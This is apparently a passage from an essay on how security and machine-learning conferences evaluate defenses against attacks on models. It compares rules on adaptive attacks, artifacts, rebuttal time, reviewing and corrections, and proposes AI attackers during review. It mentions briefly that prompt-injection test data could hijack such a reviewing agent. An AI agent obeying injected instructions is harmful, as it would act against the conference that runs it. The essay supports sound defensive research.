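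None of these calls and guides requires adaptive attack evaluation. The oldest dates from 2022, so another conference may have had such a rule earlier. By 2020, however, nearly all the image-defense papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined included an adaptive attack. If no conference required this, authors and reviewers must have established the norm informally.

Reviewers may expect adaptive attacks even where no rule requires them. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), reviewers consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and can reject it for reasons such as "weak evaluation". A reviewer who knows the field could reject a defense on those grounds if its authors tested it only with old prompts, while a reviewer from another field might be convinced by a table of failed attacks. The standard a paper has to meet under such general criteria depends heavily on who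 reviews it, and IEEE S&P accepted image defenses with impossible results in both 2023 and 2024.

### Artifacts

Rules on sharing artifacts are much stricter. USENIX's call for papers for its 2026 conference initially required authors to make all artifacts needed to evaluate a paper available at submission. A later version (USENIX, 2026) required them to be available during review. Authors could withhold an artifact only if they gave a reason.

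USENIX enforces the rule through a committee. After a paper is accepted, the committee checks that its authors have placed the promised files in a permanent archive, not just on a GitHub page, and that these match the files reviewers saw. If reviewers disagree with the authors' reasons for withholding something, the authors must share it or lose their place at the conference. Authors can limit access to sensitive files, but USENIX withdraws its acceptance if they restrict any others.

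This is a condition of acceptance, and it could help outsiders test a defense by giving them the exact code and weights. But the required check covers only whether the files are available and complete. An optional second check covers whether the code runs and reproduces the paper's results.

Neither check would catch a weak attack. Carlini broke a defense published at IEEE S&P 2024 whose evaluation code was faulty. Rerunning that code would presumably have reproduced the published figures, so the paper could have passed both checks. Sharing the code still helped, because it let an expert find the mistake later.

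USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, still requires authors to publicly release any artifact they can safely and legally share as a condition of acceptance. It gives them three extra days after submitting the paper to upload artifacts, and it accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold one. The 2026 exception was narrower and covered attack methods that people might misuse before defenses were in place.

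Authors who use the new exception should still show the material to reviewers in confidence if they can. Confidential review would suit a trained attacker like the one Yu and colleagues withheld. But authors might use the exception to withhold the defended model, which is what outsiders most need. Reviewers should rarely accept this if the undefended model is already public.

CCS also requires authors to share their artifacts or explain why they are withholding them, and reviewers may reject a paper if they can't judge its main contribution without the missing material. Authors with datasets over about 1 GB may share a representative sample, but this doesn't work for a language model, because part of its weights is useless for testing. The organizers may offer storage for files that authors can't make smaller.

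The other security conferences ask for less. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share artifacts with their submissions, and NDSS encourages authors to share them once their papers are accepted. In 2026, the Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS requires code if a paper's main contribution is a tool, such as a program that searches for attacks. It encourages code for analytical papers, and reviewers assess the authors' reasons for leaving it out.

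### The rules side by side

The table classifies these rules by strength. "Not found" means the call or guide contains no such rule, though individual reviewers may still expect the item.

| Conference and document | Threat model | Adaptive attack | Attacker budget | Human testing | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security, 2027 call | Duty to report | Not found | Not found | Not found | Condition of acceptance, with exceptions |
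| ACM CCS, 2026 call | Duty to report, or explain why not | Not found | Not found | Not found | Duty to share or explain; criterion for reviewers |
| IEEE S&P, 2027 call | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Advice |
| NDSS, 2027 call | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Advice, after acceptance |
| IEEE SaTML, 2025 call | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
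| NeurIPS main track, 2025 reviewer guide | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Criterion for reviewers, as part of reproducibility |
| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets, 2026 reviewer guide | Not found | Not found | Not found | Criterion for reviewers, in human studies only | Condition of acceptance for most tools; otherwise advice |

The table omits some venues that have their own rules, including ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences.

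The guide's only entry under human testing applies to papers mainly about human evaluation, including red-teaming. Reviewers check that the study was rigorous, paid participants fairly and had ethics approval. Nothing in the guide requires or recommends that defense authors recruit human attackers.

The pattern in the table probably reflects how much expertise it takes to check each item.

### How long authors have to run a new attack

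A reviewer's request for an adaptive attack is useful only if authors have time to run one. Conferences differ greatly in how much time they allow and what they let authors add.

| Conference | What authors can add after reviews | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* | Results that clarify open questions | 5 to 7 days for the written reply |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Replies and new information | 12 days, including discussion |
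| USENIX Security 2027 | Small changes to accepted papers | 12 days |
| IEEE SaTML 2025 | Replies and direct changes to the paper | 14 days |
| NDSS 2027 | New experiments, in a major revision | 3 to 4 weeks |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Minor experiments, in a minor revision | 7 to 8 weeks |

An author could spend ten hours attacking a defense by hand within any of these periods. Designing a good automated attack, running it on several models and checking the results could easily take more than a week.

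NDSS's procedure is best suited to requests for a better test of a defense. Its reviewers list tasks for a major revision, and the conference accepts the revised paper if the authors complete them satisfactorily. One task could be to attack a filter with a search that uses the filter's own confidence scores. USENIX stopped offering major revisions with its 2026 conference. If its reviewers doubt a paper's attack, they can reject the paper or ask the authors to discuss the limitation, but they can't easily make acceptance depend on a better test.

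At IEEE S&P in 2027, authors may add new material during the reply period only if reviewers have asked for it. Adding anything else leads to immediate rejection. An author who thinks of a stronger attack after submitting therefore cannot report it unless a reviewer requests one.

These limits are a good reason to state the expectation in the call for papers. Authors who know months ahead can plan the attack and pay for the computation. If they first hear of it from a reviewer, they may have only a few days to run the attack and a strong reason to hope it fails.

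### Whether reviewers have the time and expertise

The most practical objection to requiring adaptive attacks is that conferences have too few qualified reviewers to enforce the rule. In 2025, NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and reviewers had about five weeks to write their reviews. NDSS describes its committee's work as "many thousands of hours of volunteered effort", and SaTML rejects some papers after two reviews to reduce the workload.

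Many reviewers also have to judge work outside their specialty. NeurIPS reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 can mean that they did not check the details carefully, and a 1 means that the review is "an educated guess". CCS warns authors that any committee member may have to review any paper.

Reviewers at USENIX Security, CCS, IEEE S&P and NeurIPS also don't have to read appendices, where some papers, including Progent, put their adaptive attacks. A reviewer who reads only the main text could miss a good adaptive test, or miss that the defense did much worse on it than the headline figure. Conferences could easily fix this by requiring authors to report their strongest attack in the main text.

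The objection is strong against rules that require reviewers to judge whether an attack was good enough, but much weaker against rules that require authors to report details of the attack. A reviewer needs no special skill to check whether authors reported what the attacker knew, how they adapted the attack to the defense, how many queries they used, and how well the attack worked without the defense.

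Conferences can also make better use of the experts they have. In 2023 and 2025, SaTML required authors whose paper another conference had rejected to attach the latest reviews and explain how they had responded. If one expert notices a weak attack, the next reviewers will know about it. NeurIPS instead tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews, because they might reveal who wrote the paper. Authors can therefore submit a defense there unchanged after another conference rejects it for a weak test, and hope for less expert reviewers. SaTML preserves anonymity by having authors remove identifying details from the reviews.

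### What author checklists can do

NeurIPS could add a question about adaptive attacks to the checklist that authors already have to complete. It says in its instructions that papers without the checklist "will be desk rejected". But it also tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, so most of the practices on the checklist are not required for acceptance.

That combination would work well for adaptive attacks. Authors who had tested only old prompts would have to disclose it, and readers could judge their claims accordingly. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. Without that protection, authors would have more reason to run a token attack and answer "yes".

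*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at NeurIPS 2024 that tested whether a language model could help authors with the checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and the assistant compared their checklist answers with the text and suggested improvements. More than 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, and about as many planned to revise their paper or answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict.

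Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors could get better scores from the assistant by inventing justifications rather than improving the paper. This would be a serious problem for a question about adaptive attacks, because a made-up account of a determined attack can sound just like a real one. An assistant could still help honest authors by reminding them to state a budget.

### What happens when an accepted defense is broken

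The calls for papers include no procedure for correcting a paper when someone breaks its defense after acceptance. CCS warns that authors who fabricate results may face retraction, but testing a defense with a weak attack is usually an honest mistake. Carlini reported the broken IEEE S&P defense on a personal website, where readers of the original paper may never see the report.

IEEE S&P publishes a short review with each accepted paper. The review gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns, and the authors may reply. A reviewer who doubts the attacks used to test a promising defense can therefore accept the paper and warn publicly that nobody has tested the defense properly. However, the conference removes concerns that the authors have addressed in their final version, and the call for papers provides no way to add attacks discovered later.

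Corrections therefore depend on re-attack studies, which need a venue. For 2026, USENIX invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", a category that fits re-attack studies. It dropped the category for 2027 without giving a reason in the call. Researchers can still submit re-attack studies as ordinary papers, but reviewers will judge them on originality. That could count against work like the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which needed no new techniques.

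The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track has a category for stress-testing earlier evaluations, and its reviewers count exposing a failure as an original contribution. The 2026 main track also accepts papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result, though it sets a high bar for their significance and originality.

### Whether AI could attack submissions during review

If experts are scarce, a conference could have AI agents attack each defense during review. USENIX already uses a simpler public tool that automatically checks for invented references, and it encourages authors to run the tool before submitting. A conference could likewise make its automated attacker public and encourage authors to run it before they submit.

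The 2025 benchmark AutoAdvExBench was an early test of whether AI systems can break defenses. They broke 87% of the image defenses presented as tidy exercises but only 37% of those with real research code. Much stronger models are now available, so these figures are probably too low for current systems. However, image defenses are easier to score than language-model defenses.

Even an attacker with a 37% success rate would be useful. If a conference received 50 breakable defenses, the attacker would expose about 18 of them before acceptance decisions. Reviewers could confirm each break by running the attack and reading the model's answers, which takes far less skill than inventing the attack. But they could not assume the other 32 were robust.

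Current rules would make such a system hard to introduce. Reviewers in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track may not use language models or AI agents. CCS forbids reviewers from giving any part of a submission to a public AI service, and USENIX allows only a paper's assigned reviewers to access its artifacts. These rules mostly protect authors' unpublished work. A conference could protect it just as well by running the attacker on its own computers, though USENIX and NeurIPS would still have to change their rules. In 2026, the NeurIPS main track started an experiment that gives reviewers approved AI help through its review website.

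The attacking agent would also need protection from the submissions. Submitted code might be harmful, so NeurIPS advises reviewers to run it only in an isolated environment. The test data in prompt injection papers could also hijack the agent.

The cost of running so many queries would limit how many papers a conference could test thoroughly. Authors would also learn to build defenses that stop the conference's attacker, as they could with AutoAttack. Conferences could reduce both problems by having authors run a public version of the attacker before submission and report the result alongside their own adaptive attack. Organizers could save a stronger, private version for the papers that make the boldest claims.
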